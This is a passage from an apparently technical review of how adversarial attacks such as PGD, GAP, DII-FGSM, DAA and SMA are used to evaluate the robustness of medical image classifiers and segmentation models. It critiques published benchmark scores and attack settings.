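An attack that makes little use of the tested model can give an even more misleading score. Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, attacked a U-Net that outlines cell nuclei and found that FGSM, PGD and Square Attack reduced IoU by only 3.5%. They had prepared FGSM and PGD on an unrelated dataset to imitate an attacker without access to the model. The small loss of IoU is therefore weak evidence that the U-Net would resist a white-box attack.

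### Newer attacks on segmentation

Since 2022, researchers working on natural images have designed attacks to reduce wasted effort. *SegPGD* (2022) keeps cross-entropy but weights correct and wrong pixels separately. All the weight is on the correct pixels at the first step, and the weight on the wrong pixels then rises until the two are almost equal. This helps to stop the wrong pixels from becoming correct again. In the table above, the correct pixel's influence falls from 0.10 at the start to about 0.05 at the end, while the wrong pixel's rises from 0 to about 0.50.

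CosPGD, which Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper introduced in 2023, multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the true label, instead of dividing the pixels into two groups. This factor is close to 1 for a confident correct prediction and close to 0 for a confident wrong one. The same two pixels now have influences of about 0.10 and 0.01, similar to those under Dice loss.

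In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2024), Croce, Singh and Hein used an ensemble attack that runs AutoPGD with several losses designed for segmentation and keeps the worst result for each image. They found that earlier attacks had severely overestimated robustness, and that existing adversarially trained segmentation models had little or no robustness.

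That result does not carry over directly to medical models, which often have two classes instead of dozens, but it is still a good reason to retest them. The adversarially trained U-Net in the survey has a Dice of 0.694 under the strongest attack listed for it, 20-step PGD with a single loss. ROG's scores come from AutoPGD runs of five to 20 iterations. Either model might do much worse in a longer test with several losses.

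There is little sign that medical defence studies have adopted these newer attacks. The table by Dong and colleagues lists no study that used SegPGD, CosPGD or the 2024 ensemble. But its latest segmentation studies date from 2022, the year SegPGD appeared, so it cannot show whether later studies used these attacks.

Several later medical studies also tested attacks in the frequency domain. Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*, designed an attack that changes the frequency components of a 3D scan instead of its individual voxels. It fooled models more often than voxel attacks that altered the scan about as visibly. Training on scans altered this way improved robustness to both kinds of attack.

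Malik and colleagues (2024) used pixel and frequency attacks to compare convolutional, transformer and Mamba models on four sets of CT and MRI scans. They also filtered the perturbations to find out which frequencies cause the damage. The filter converts the difference between the attacked and original scans into frequency components, keeps only a chosen block of them, converts that block back and adds the result to the original scan. To keep the low frequencies, they used a cube with 8, 16 or 32 components along each side.

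This kind of test is especially useful for defences that rely on denoising, because a filter that removes fine noise may leave a smoother perturbation untouched. In the 2026 ultrasound study *Adversarial robustness of deep learning based thyroid nodule segmentation*, three defences helped against a pixel attack but not a frequency attack, which fits this explanation. The pixel attack adds speckle-like noise near the nodule's boundary, and the frequency attack shifts the phase of selected frequency components across the image. Both are black-box attacks made for ultrasound, so the three defences still need to be tested against a white-box segmentation attack such as SegPGD.

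## What do GAP, transferred attacks and attacks made for medical images add?

Four of the eight attacks in the survey by Dong and colleagues remain: GAP, DII-FGSM, DAA and SMA.

### How Generative Adversarial Perturbations works

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, train a generator, which is a neural network that outputs a perturbation the size of an image. The classifier under attack keeps its weights throughout. Each training step runs as follows:

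1. The generator takes an input and outputs a perturbation G.
2. The attack multiplies G by min(1, ε/‖G‖), which shrinks the perturbation if it exceeds the budget.
3. It adds the result to a training image, clips the pixel values to the valid range and passes the image to the classifier.
4. It adjusts the generator's weights to lower the loss −log H, where H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the true label.

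The generator takes the image itself as input in the image-specific form, while in the universal form it turns a fixed random pattern into one perturbation that the attacker adds to every image. After training, the attacker can produce a perturbation in milliseconds without using the classifier.

GAP papers usually report the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. On ImageNet, with an L∞ limit of 10 on a 0–255 scale, a universal perturbation from GAP fooled three classifiers on 80% to 84% of images. An older method, which adds up perturbations computed for individual images, reached 78% to 79%.

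### Why surviving one generator is weak evidence

PGD repeatedly adjusts the change to an image using the classifier's gradients. A trained generator makes one attempt per image without feedback, and its weights are a compromise across all the training images. If the attempt fails, the classifier may be robust on that image, but the generator may also be too small, badly trained or unsuited to the image.

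The scaling step can also leave part of an L∞ budget unused. If one pixel of G is four times the limit, the attack divides the whole perturbation by four, whereas PGD clips only the pixels that exceed the limit.

In one of Poursaeed and colleagues' tests, the generator was less effective than the older method. With an L2 limit of 2,000, its universal perturbation fooled ResNet-152 on 79.5% of images, compared with 88.5% for the older method. Someone who had run only GAP would have overestimated the network's robustness to universal perturbations by at least nine percentage points.

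An evaluator also has to train a new generator for each defended model, because using perturbations from a generator trained on the undefended model would be a transferred attack.

### What a universal perturbation tests

A universal perturbation represents an attacker who cannot compute a new change for every patient. For example, someone who tampered with the software between a scanner and a diagnostic model could add the same pattern to every scan.

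This attacker is weaker than the one PGD represents, so accuracy under the worst universal perturbation is at least as high as robust accuracy at the same budget. For example, suppose one perturbation makes the model misclassify half of the images and another makes it misclassify the other half. Robust accuracy is 0%, because every image has an adversarial example, but either perturbation alone leaves 50% accuracy.

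A universal attack therefore cannot replace PGD as a test of robust accuracy. It tests whether many images share a weakness that one pattern can exploit. If a universal perturbation fools the model on an image where PGD failed at the same budget, the PGD search was too weak.

### GAP and PGD on three diagnostic models

The survey lists one medical defence study for GAP. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked a melanoma classifier, a diabetic retinopathy classifier and CheXNet, which predicts 14 findings on chest X-rays. They used the image-specific form of GAP, so they did not test universal perturbations. They ran GAP on images that its generator had not seen in training. The table gives the accuracy of the undefended models.

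| Task and dataset | Clean | PGD, 2/255, 1 step | PGD, 4/255, 4 steps | GAP, limit 7 | GAP, limit 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (ISIC) | 87.5% | 10.8% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 21.9% |
| Retinopathy (Messidor) | 89.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 23.0% |
| Chest findings (ChestX-ray14) | 86.5% | 64.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 39.5% |

Xu and colleagues give no unit for GAP's L∞ limits, but the limits are probably on the scale from 0 to 255. If so, every change allowed for PGD at 2/255 was also allowed for GAP at 7. PGD at 2/255 left 10.8% accuracy on melanoma, so if both attacks used the same images, true robust accuracy at 7/255 can be no higher than that, and GAP's 30.1% is at least 19 points too high. At the larger limits, GAP left more than 20% accuracy on two tasks where a four-step PGD attack with a smaller limit left none.

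The generator worked about as well on new images as on its training images, so overfitting does not explain the gap. On melanoma at limit 7, accuracy was 31.1% on the training images and 30.1% on the new ones.

On the chest X-rays, GAP at limit 11 reduced accuracy to 39.5%, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell only from 0.807 to 0.748. PGD at 4/255 left accuracy higher, at 45.5%, but AUC much lower, at 0.308. AUC measures how often a patient with a disease gets a higher score than a patient without it. GAP therefore seems to have shifted most scores in the same direction, which moved many across the decision threshold but changed their order little. A hospital might undo part of GAP's damage by moving the threshold, but this would not help against PGD.

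### The two defences that GAP never tested

Xu and colleagues also proposed two forms of adversarial training. Multi-Perturbations Adversarial Training draws a new budget between 0.01 and 0.04 and a new number of PGD steps for each training batch. Misclassification-Aware Adversarial Training adds a penalty when the model's output changes under attack. The penalty is larger when the model gives an image's true class a low probability.

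They tested both defences with four-step PGD at 4/255 and reported no GAP results for either. In this study, GAP measures how vulnerable the undefended models are and provides no evidence about the defences.

| Task | Standard adversarial training | Multi-Perturbations | Misclassification-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.2% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Retinopathy | 25.0% | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| Chest findings | 81.6% | 83.9% | Not applicable |

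Four steps of PGD are a weak test. The same attack left an undefended VGG19 network with 52.8% accuracy on the melanoma images, and more steps would probably have lowered that figure.

The melanoma scores may also reflect a model that calls nearly everything benign. Xu and colleagues measured how often predictions change as an image gradually becomes noisier, blurrier or more tilted. After Multi-Perturbations training, this rate fell from 9.52% to 0.0% for the melanoma model, but a model that always gives the same answer would also score 0.0%. The accuracies reported for several other networks are consistent with a test set of 379 images. The test set in a 2016 melanoma challenge is that size, and 304 of its images are benign. Labelling all 379 benign would give an accuracy of 80.2%, exactly the score for standard adversarial training. An AUC for the defended models would have shown whether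 this was the problem, but the results include only accuracy.

### DII-FGSM: random resizing to help transfer

A multi-step attack can overfit to the network it was computed on, much as a classifier can overfit to its training images. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, reduce this by changing the image at random before each gradient calculation:

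xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(T(xᵗ), y)) ).

With probability 0.5, T enlarges the 299 by 299 image to a random size below 330 by 330, then randomly pads it with zeros to 330 by 330. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. A perturbation that works at many sizes and positions is less likely to depend on the details of one network.

Xie and colleagues computed adversarial examples on Inception-v3 with an L∞ budget of 15/255, using 5,000 ImageNet images that every network had classified correctly. The table gives the attack success rates.

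| Attack | Inception-v3 itself | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| Multi-step FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| DII-FGSM | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| DII-FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 7.0% |

The random resizing more than doubled the success rate of multi-step FGSM on the two ordinary networks without weakening it on Inception-v3. DII-FGSM is therefore useful mainly when the evaluator cannot attack the defended model directly. It is a poor test of adversarial training. The adversarially trained network still classified 93% of the images correctly when attacked with the momentum version, but those examples were computed on an undefended network, and a white-box attack could do far more damage.

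*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing can hurt transfer when the substitute model is robust. A researcher who uses an adversarially trained substitute, perhaps to imitate a defended target, should therefore also run the attack without resizing.

### DAA: attacking a batch of images together

PGD treats every image separately. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, instead update a batch of M images together. In the main version of DAA, the gradient for image i becomes

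∇L(xᵢ) + (c/M) · Σⱼ [ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ∇L(xⱼ) + ∇ₓⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ].

K is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones, and c is a constant. The first term in the bracket adds the gradients of similar images. The second term pushes xᵢ away from them, so the adversarial examples spread out. DAA then updates the image using the sign of the result and projects it back into the perturbation budget, as PGD does. With c = 0 or a single image in the batch, DAA is the same as PGD.

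Zheng and colleagues argue that PGD's examples are not globally optimal because PGD computes each one independently. However, the L∞ limit applies to each image separately, so a perfect search on each image would also maximise the average loss. DAA can help the search escape a poor local maximum, but it does not represent a stronger attacker.

DAA's gains over PGD were modest. A single run of DAA left Mądry and colleagues' defended digit classifier with about 90.5% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for PGD. With 50 restarts, accuracy was 88.79% under DAA and 89.49% under PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DAA was ahead by only 0.11 points with cross-entropy loss, and PGD was ahead by 0.03 points with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

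Zheng and colleagues suspect that a batch of photographs represents the full variety of photographs too poorly to help. Their choice of K may also contribute, because it gives an image at the median distance a weight of only 1/M, or 0.5% in a batch of 200, and the formula then divides by M again. Other images therefore barely affect the step unless they are unusually close or have much larger gradients. The score can also change with the composition of the batch, so a paper that uses DAA needs to report the batch size.

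*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) uses a budget that the images actually share. It collects adversarial examples from attacks such as AutoPGD and Carlini-Wagner, then divides the probability assigned to each image among them so that the whole distribution stays within the budget.

### Five attacks and three defences on chest X-rays

*A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rao, Cao and colleagues, 2020) compared FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM (multi-step FGSM with momentum), DAA and DII-FGSM on six findings from CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays. The attacks targeted four networks whose AUCs on clean images ranged from 0.83 to 0.88. The table averages the individual networks' results. In the last column, the attacker computed each adversarial example on three networks together and tested it on the fourth.

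| Attack | White-box AUC | Transferred from one network | Transferred from three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.284 | 0.500 | 0.469 |
| PGD | 0.052 | 0.357 | 0.238 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.049 | 0.327 | 0.219 |
| DAA | 0.039 | 0.305 | 0.193 |
| DII-FGSM | 0.054 | 0.312 | 0.137 |

The four multi-step attacks were almost equally damaging in the white-box test. DII-FGSM had a clear advantage only in transfer from three networks. DAA had the lowest average in transfer from one network, mostly because of examples computed on Inception v3, but DII-FGSM was the strongest attack in seven of the 12 pairings.

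These attacks had a budget of 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is about 77/255, a clearly visible change. The AUC under several attacks rose again when the budget reached 0.25 or 0.3. As with FGSM on the retinopathy task, this rise shows only that the attacks' search got worse, although Rao and colleagues concluded that very large perturbations can weaken an attack.

They then tested PGD adversarial training on a DenseNet-121, apparently at 4/255. White-box attacks lowered its AUC from 0.876 on clean images to 0.807 under PGD, 0.804 under MI-FGSM, 0.808 under DII-FGSM and 0.836 under DAA. DAA was the weakest multi-step attack on the defended model, although it had been the strongest on the undefended ones. FGSM examples computed on an undefended ResNet-50 lowered the defended model's AUC slightly more (to 0.840) than those computed on the defended model itself (0.858). A white-box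 attacker could have used the ResNet-50 examples too, so the white-box FGSM score certainly overstates the model's robustness.

The second defence, the pixel deflection transform, replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then removes noise. With it, the network kept an AUC of about 0.69 under all five attacks, close to its AUC of 0.703 on clean images. The attacker computed the adversarial examples on the network without this defence, so these are transferred attacks, even where Rao and colleagues call them white-box.

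Their own proposal combines the two defences. They report that it beats adversarial training alone when the budget exceeds 0.03, but they tested the adversarially trained model on PGD examples computed on that same model, and the combination on PGD examples computed on an undefended DenseNet-121. That difference could entirely explain the higher score. The survey lists DAA and DII-FGSM for the study, but the proposed defence was tested only with PGD.

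### The Stabilized Medical Attack

*Stabilized Medical Image Attacks* introduced SMA to work more consistently than FGSM and PGD across types of medical image. It begins with an ordinary FGSM step. From the second iteration, it tries to increase

L( f(x + η), y ) − α · L( f(x + η), f(x + W∗η) ),

where η is the current perturbation and W∗η is the same perturbation after Gaussian blurring. The first part, the deviation term, moves the prediction away from the true label. The second, the stabilisation term, penalises a perturbation whose effect changes when it is blurred. This should favour smooth patterns over fine noise.

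Qi, Gong and colleagues ran every attack for ten iterations. On retinal photographs, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 67.5% under PGD and 57.4% under SMA. In lung segmentation on CT scans, it fell from 87.8% to 69.4% under PGD and 60.8% under SMA. In object detection on endoscopy images, DAG lowered the average precision further than SMA did (to 2.7% instead of 3.5%) but reduced the overlap between predicted and true boxes less.

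Removing the stabilisation term raised accuracy under attack by 12 points on the retinal images and eight on the CT scans, so the term makes the attack stronger at these settings. The results without it are identical to those listed for "FGSM", which suggests that this comparison used a multi-step version of FGSM.

SMA's advantage over PGD may not carry over to other settings. On the endoscopy images, PGD was still getting stronger between 15 and 25 iterations, so stopping it after ten weakened it. The retinal budget was only 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about one hundredth of a brightness level in an 8-bit image, so saving the attacked image in that format would erase the perturbation. At a more usual budget, PGD alone might bring an undefended model's score close to zero, leaving SMA little room to do better. Qi and colleagues did not attack any defended models, where a better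 search would be most useful.

### New medical attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks restrict where or how an image can change. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator, as GAP does, but confines the perturbation to the lesion. Its loss is designed to cause an error, disrupt the image regions that the classifier relies on and preserve local texture. On retinal images with five grades, its success rate averaged 90.3% across source and target networks. It did not consistently outperform older attacks, and PGD did about two points better when DenseNet was the source.

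The LatAtk scores are hard to reuse for two reasons. Li and colleagues give the perturbation limit as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. When calculating the success rate, they check only that the source network classified the original image correctly, so an image that the target network already got wrong can count as a success.

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *When Background Matters* and change only the background. Their attack, MedFocusLeak, targets models that read a medical image and answer in text. It computes the perturbation on four openly available image encoders at a budget of 16/255 and is designed to draw the target model's attention away from the diseased area. A language model grades how plausibly wrong the answer is. On one open model, InternVL-8B, the attack scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the best of five older attacks. These grades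 cannot be converted into robust accuracy.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* describes an attack that encodes an X-ray, adds noise and uses a fixed image generator to remove the noise, guided by a text prompt. The attack adjusts only the prompt's encoding, until the classifier fails. It sets no limit on how much the pixels can change, but clinicians' readings stayed the same for most of the resulting images.

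The diffusion attack did more damage than FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner in the same tests, reducing AUC to 0.39–0.56 for a single disease and 0.44–0.49 for several. But Xu and colleagues had already reduced CheXNet's AUC to 0.31 with only four steps of PGD at 4/255. Although the models and data differ, the comparison suggests that the newer study's PGD attack had a small budget or a weak search.

None of these attacks appears to have become a standard test. SMA comes closest, since Dong and colleagues include it in their benchmark and Li and colleagues compare LatAtk with it. But the diffusion study compares its attack only with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and Ghosh and colleagues use five attacks developed for general images. The new attacks also differ in which parts of the image they can change. LatAtk changes only the lesion, MedFocusLeak leaves it untouched, and the diffusion attack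 can alter the whole image, so a defence could do well against one and fail against another.

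## How much does the score change with the attack?

An evaluator has to hold the model fixed to measure the effect of the attack alone. Dong and colleagues did this in their classification benchmark by running the same attacks on each trained network.

### The classification benchmark

The benchmark uses two datasets. Messidor contains 1,200 retinal photographs in four grades of retinopathy, with 960 for training and 240 for testing. ISIC 2017 contains 2,750 skin images in three classes. Each dataset also has a two-class version, which makes four tasks.

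For each task, Dong and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 in the ordinary way and five with different forms of adversarial training:

- PGD training, the standard form, uses PGD examples as training data.
- TRADES penalises the network when its output changes between an image and its adversarial version.
- MART gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong.
- Multi-Perturbations training varies the budget and the number of PGD steps.
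- HAT (helper-based adversarial training) adds extra examples meant to limit the loss of clean accuracy.

Every network was attacked at L∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. PGD ran for 20 steps of 1/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack also had a fixed budget, so it was probably PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The table gives accuracy (%) on four-grade Messidor at 8/255.

| Attack | Undefended | PGD training | TRADES | MART | Multi-Perturbations | HAT |
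|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 46.7 | 44.6 | 42.5 | 47.3 | 46.7 |
| FGSM | 20.4 | 35.8 | 19.2 | 39.2 | 37.7 | 13.3 |
| PGD | 0.0 | 30.0 | 15.4 | 37.1 | 34.3 | 11.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0 | 27.9 | 13.3 | 36.3 | 30.8 | 7.9 |
| SMA | 0.0 | 28.6 | 12.9 | 36.4 | 30.3 | 4.8 |
| Square Attack | 0.0 | 29.2 | 16.3 | 40.4 | 30.7 | 6.3 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0 | 28.3 | 12.5 | 36.7 | 29.8 | 1.7 |

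The HAT model classifies 32 of the 240 images correctly under FGSM but only 4 under AutoAttack. For the same model and budget, a paper that used only FGSM would report eight times the accuracy of one that used AutoAttack.

Accuracy varies much less with the attack for the other defended models. The PGD-trained model's accuracy ranges from 27.9% under Carlini-Wagner to 35.8% under FGSM, with a difference of only 1.7 points between PGD and AutoAttack. MART's accuracy is between 36.3% and 40.4% under all the attacks.

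AutoAttack does not always give the lowest score. The Carlini-Wagner attack broke one more image than AutoAttack on both the PGD-trained and MART models. AutoAttack does not include that attack, so counting an image as broken when either attack succeeds could give a lower score than either attack alone.

An SMA accuracy of 4.8% would be 11.5 images out of 240, so the SMA scores may be averages over several runs. The survey's SMA score of 12.9% for HAT on the three-class skin task at 4/255 is probably a misprint, because the other white-box attacks leave accuracy between 32.8% and 35.3%.

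### Which change of attack matters most?

Five defences on four tasks give 20 defended models. At 8/255, replacing FGSM with PGD lowered their accuracy by a median of 3.8 points and by as much as 11.8. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered it by a further 1.8 points at the median. HAT on four-grade Messidor lost the most in this second step, 9.6 points, and no other model lost more than 4.5.

PGD was therefore a fairly good substitute for AutoAttack on most of these models, but an evaluator could not have known in advance that HAT would be the exception. The agreement between the two attacks also applies only to adversarial training, which usually leaves gradients that attacks can use.

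The attacks give more similar scores at small budgets. At 1/255, all five white-box attacks leave the HAT model with 42.5% accuracy on four-grade Messidor.

FGSM can make an undefended model look defended. On the two-class skin task at 8/255, the undefended network has 34.5% accuracy under FGSM and 1.6% under AutoAttack. The PGD-trained network has 34.8% under AutoAttack. If one paper tested the undefended network with FGSM and another tested the PGD-trained network with AutoAttack, the two networks would appear equally robust.

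### Does the attack change the ranking?

On ResNet-18 at 8/255, replacing PGD with AutoAttack never reverses the order of two defences, but replacing FGSM with PGD sometimes does. On the two-class skin task, for example, MART ranks first under FGSM, with 40.9%, but third under PGD, with 34.5%. Multi-Perturbations training ranks first under PGD, with 38.0%. Rankings can also change with the perturbation budget.

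Changing the network affected the score more than any of these changes of attack. Dong and colleagues repeated the multi-class tests on Wide-ResNet-28-10, a larger network, and MobileNetV2, a small one designed for phones. The table gives accuracy (%) under AutoAttack on four-grade Messidor at 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 28.3 | 41.5 | 24.2 |
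| TRADES | 12.5 | 42.8 | 25.0 |
| MART | 36.7 | 40.3 | 26.8 |
| Multi-Perturbations | 29.8 | 43.7 | 27.0 |
| HAT | 1.7 | 43.9 | 27.5 |

HAT moves from last place on ResNet-18 to first on Wide-ResNet, while MART moves from first to last. HAT's lead on Wide-ResNet is 0.2 points, less than one image out of 240, so the top two are effectively tied. HAT's rise from 1.7% to 43.9% is much too large to dismiss as negligible.

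HAT is also last on ResNet-18 and first on Wide-ResNet under PGD, so the attack did not cause this reversal. Network capacity, which Dong and colleagues conclude correlates strongly with robustness, cannot explain HAT's results either, because MobileNetV2 is smaller than ResNet-18 but scores 27.5%. Different training settings or a training run that went badly seem more likely explanations. Testing only ResNet-18 would have led a reader to reject HAT, even though the results on the other two networks favour it.

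### White-box and transferred scores

Dong and colleagues also computed adversarial examples on MobileNetV2 and tested them on ResNet-18. The table gives the accuracy of the undefended ResNet-18 on the three-class skin task at 8/255.

| Attack | White-box | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.4% | 38.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.4% | 19.3% |
| SMA | 0.3% | 17.2% |

The network has almost no robustness, but it still reaches 38.5% accuracy under transferred PGD. The three attacks score almost the same in the white-box test, but accuracy is more than twice as high under transferred PGD as under transferred SMA. An attack's white-box score is therefore a poor predictor of how well its examples transfer.

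Transferred scores are even more misleading for the defended models on the same task.

| Training | Clean | Transferred PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.0% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 47.6% | 12.7% |
| MART | 49.6% | 45.6% | 14.0% |
| Multi-Perturbations | 52.8% | 47.8% | 22.5% |
| HAT | 57.1% | 50.7% | 12.5% |

HAT ranks first under transferred PGD and last under AutoAttack. The transferred examples lower every model's accuracy by only four to six points, so the models rank in almost the same order as they do by clean accuracy. For these models, the transferred test therefore mostly measures clean accuracy.

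Querying the model makes a black-box attacker much more effective. Square Attack reduces the same HAT model to 19.2%.

### Signs of a failing attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest a gradient attack is not working properly. Medical studies contain examples of at least four of these.

| Sign | Example on medical images |
|---|---|
| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | FGSM on undefended four-grade Messidor leaves 9.2% at 4/255 and 20.4% at 8/255 |
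| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | On undefended two-class Messidor at 1/255, Square Attack leaves 13.3% and PGD 21.3% |
| One step does more damage than many | On skin-lesion segmentation, Dice is 84.4% under FGSM and 89.3% under PGD |
| An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images | On CT scans, an L2 Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds less often than a one-step attack |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | No example here |

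On an undefended network, these signs usually point to a weak attack, not to gradient masking.

PGD also gets no stronger with a larger budget on the undefended two-class skin model. The model's accuracy under PGD is 12.5% at 4/255 and 12.8% at 8/255, while under Square Attack it falls from 15.6% to 2.9%. Carlini-Wagner lowers it to 2.1% at 8/255. PGD should take nearly the same steps with either loss on a two-class task, so the likely cause is a vanishing cross-entropy gradient. That would leave PGD stuck on the same images at any budget.

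*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) shows this problem on a non-medical classifier. The gradient measured 2.07 on images where the attack succeeded and 0.03 where it failed. White-box FGSM reduced accuracy to 14.04%, while FGSM examples from a separately trained network reduced it to 13.22%. The separate network's gradients still gave a useful attack direction on images where the target's own gradients did not.

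The cause is less clear in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, where Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues attacked chest X-ray models with PGD. Top-1 accuracy, which checks only the highest-scoring finding, rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the perturbation budget increased. They called this unexpected and suggested that 25 steps were too few to search the larger region. But the corresponding score for the top three findings fell from 34.56% to 13%, so the larger budget may have let PGD disrupt findings that top-1 accuracy does not count.

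Square Attack also shows that PGD overestimates the robustness of HAT on four-grade Messidor. At 8/255, accuracy is 6.3% under Square Attack and 11.3% under PGD. An evaluator who ran only FGSM and PGD would have had no warning that AutoAttack could reduce accuracy to 1.7%, because accuracy under PGD falls steadily as the budget grows and stays below accuracy under FGSM.

Ghamizi and colleagues tested six chest X-ray models, each on PGD examples computed on that model (white-box) and on each of the other five (transferred). Three of the models had lower top-1 accuracy on every set of transferred examples than on the white-box examples. One of these, trained on several datasets combined, had 4.78% accuracy under white-box PGD and between 2.25% and 2.53% on the transferred examples. Each model's accuracy was nearly the same whichever other model the examples came from, so the transferred perturbations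 may have had little effect. Comparing these results with top-1 accuracy on clean images would show whether they did.

In the same study, PGD aimed at findings that rarely occur together with the predicted disease reduced the top-1 accuracy of a model trained on the NIH dataset to 2.69%, compared with 13.78% under an untargeted attack. The study attributes the lower score to the new threat model, but any error counts as a success for an untargeted attacker, including the errors that the targeted attack caused. If both attacks had the same budget, the 13.78% overestimates the model's robustness to untargeted attacks by at least 11 points.

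**Number of steps.** The skin-lesion result in the table comes from *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025), where both attacks had a budget of 0.01. On images of bowel polyps, PGD left a Dice of 79.2% and FGSM left 75.1%, even though PGD had three times the budget. PGD may have taken too few steps, or steps that were too small. This is a simpler explanation than the paper's suggestion that colour images may resist attack because two colour channels can retain information when an attack alters the third. An L∞ attack can change all three channels, and FGSM did more damage on the same images.

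PGD was also weaker than FGSM in three of the six comparisons in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. For example, the AUC of a ResNet that detects collapsed lung tissue was 0.745 under PGD and 0.733 under FGSM. This supports the suspicion that the paper's new diffusion attack looked strong partly because the PGD baseline was weak.

*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) averages its FGSM and PGD scores over several attack strengths, so readers cannot tell from the averages whether accuracy rose as the attacks got stronger. The paper warns that its short PGD attacks are not a comprehensive robustness assessment.

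*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tests a network that stands in for a human reader when researchers choose CT scan settings. The L2 Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded less often than a one-step gradient attack but made less visible changes. The paper attributes the smaller changes to how the attack optimises the image. Because this attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, a low success rate suggests that it stopped too soon or gave too little weight to causing an error.

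Some attacks fail because of faults in their code. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that many attacks return the last image in the search, even if it is not adversarial and an earlier one was. Keeping the best image found during the run, as AutoPGD does, fixes this.

### A skin-cancer comparison from 2025

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* more recently compared attacks on fixed models. It used five networks trained to separate benign from malignant skin lesions, with PGD adversarial training at 2/255, and attacked each at 4/255 on 660 test images. The last column of the table gives accuracy under AutoPGD with cross-entropy loss.

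| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.15% | 82.73% | 66.21% | 27.88% |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.15% | 85.61% | 64.70% | 46.97% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.15% | 66.36% | 19.85% | 0.15% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.52% | 80.76% | 46.06% | 7.42% |
| ConvNeXt | 82.27% | 81.21% | 78.64% | 73.79% |

The attack makes a much larger difference here than in most of the survey's results. ResNet-50's score drops 38 points when AutoPGD replaces PGD, and EfficientNet-B2's drops 39. The ranking also changes, as DenseNet-121 leads ConvNeXt by four points under FGSM but trails it by 27 under AutoPGD.

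Four of the scores are higher than the same network's clean accuracy, although true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so training on attacked images may have taught the networks to recognise the label from the perturbation. ResNet-50's AUC on clean images is 0.45, slightly worse than chance, which also suggests that its adversarial training went wrong.

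The defended ConvNeXt's result looks more credible, since its accuracy falls steadily from the clean score through FGSM and PGD to AutoPGD. But the undefended ConvNeXt also kept 12.73% accuracy under AutoPGD, while the other four undefended networks fell to 0.30% or less. ConvNeXt may be somewhat more robust even without a defence, or AutoPGD may be less effective at finding adversarial examples for it. In that second case, the defended version's 73.79% is also too high. The paper describes its test as the "gold standard" AutoAttack suite, but its settings list only AutoPGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack.

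### Seven attacks in 2026

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on seven networks, using four medical datasets and five budgets. In the white-box tests, FGSM had an average success rate of 91.5%, compared with at least 97.7% for the five multi-step attacks that used a single network. When the examples were transferred to other networks, these six attacks all had success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. The seventh attack, which combined gradients from several networks, reached 92.3%.

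These figures are weak evidence about diagnostic models. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet but not on the medical images, so the networks had never learned the diagnoses. Their success rate can also include images the networks misclassified before the attack. Transformers on chest X-rays had a success rate of 100% in both the white-box and transferred tests, which would happen if nearly every prediction had been wrong before the attack.

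## What happens when the attack is designed against the defence?

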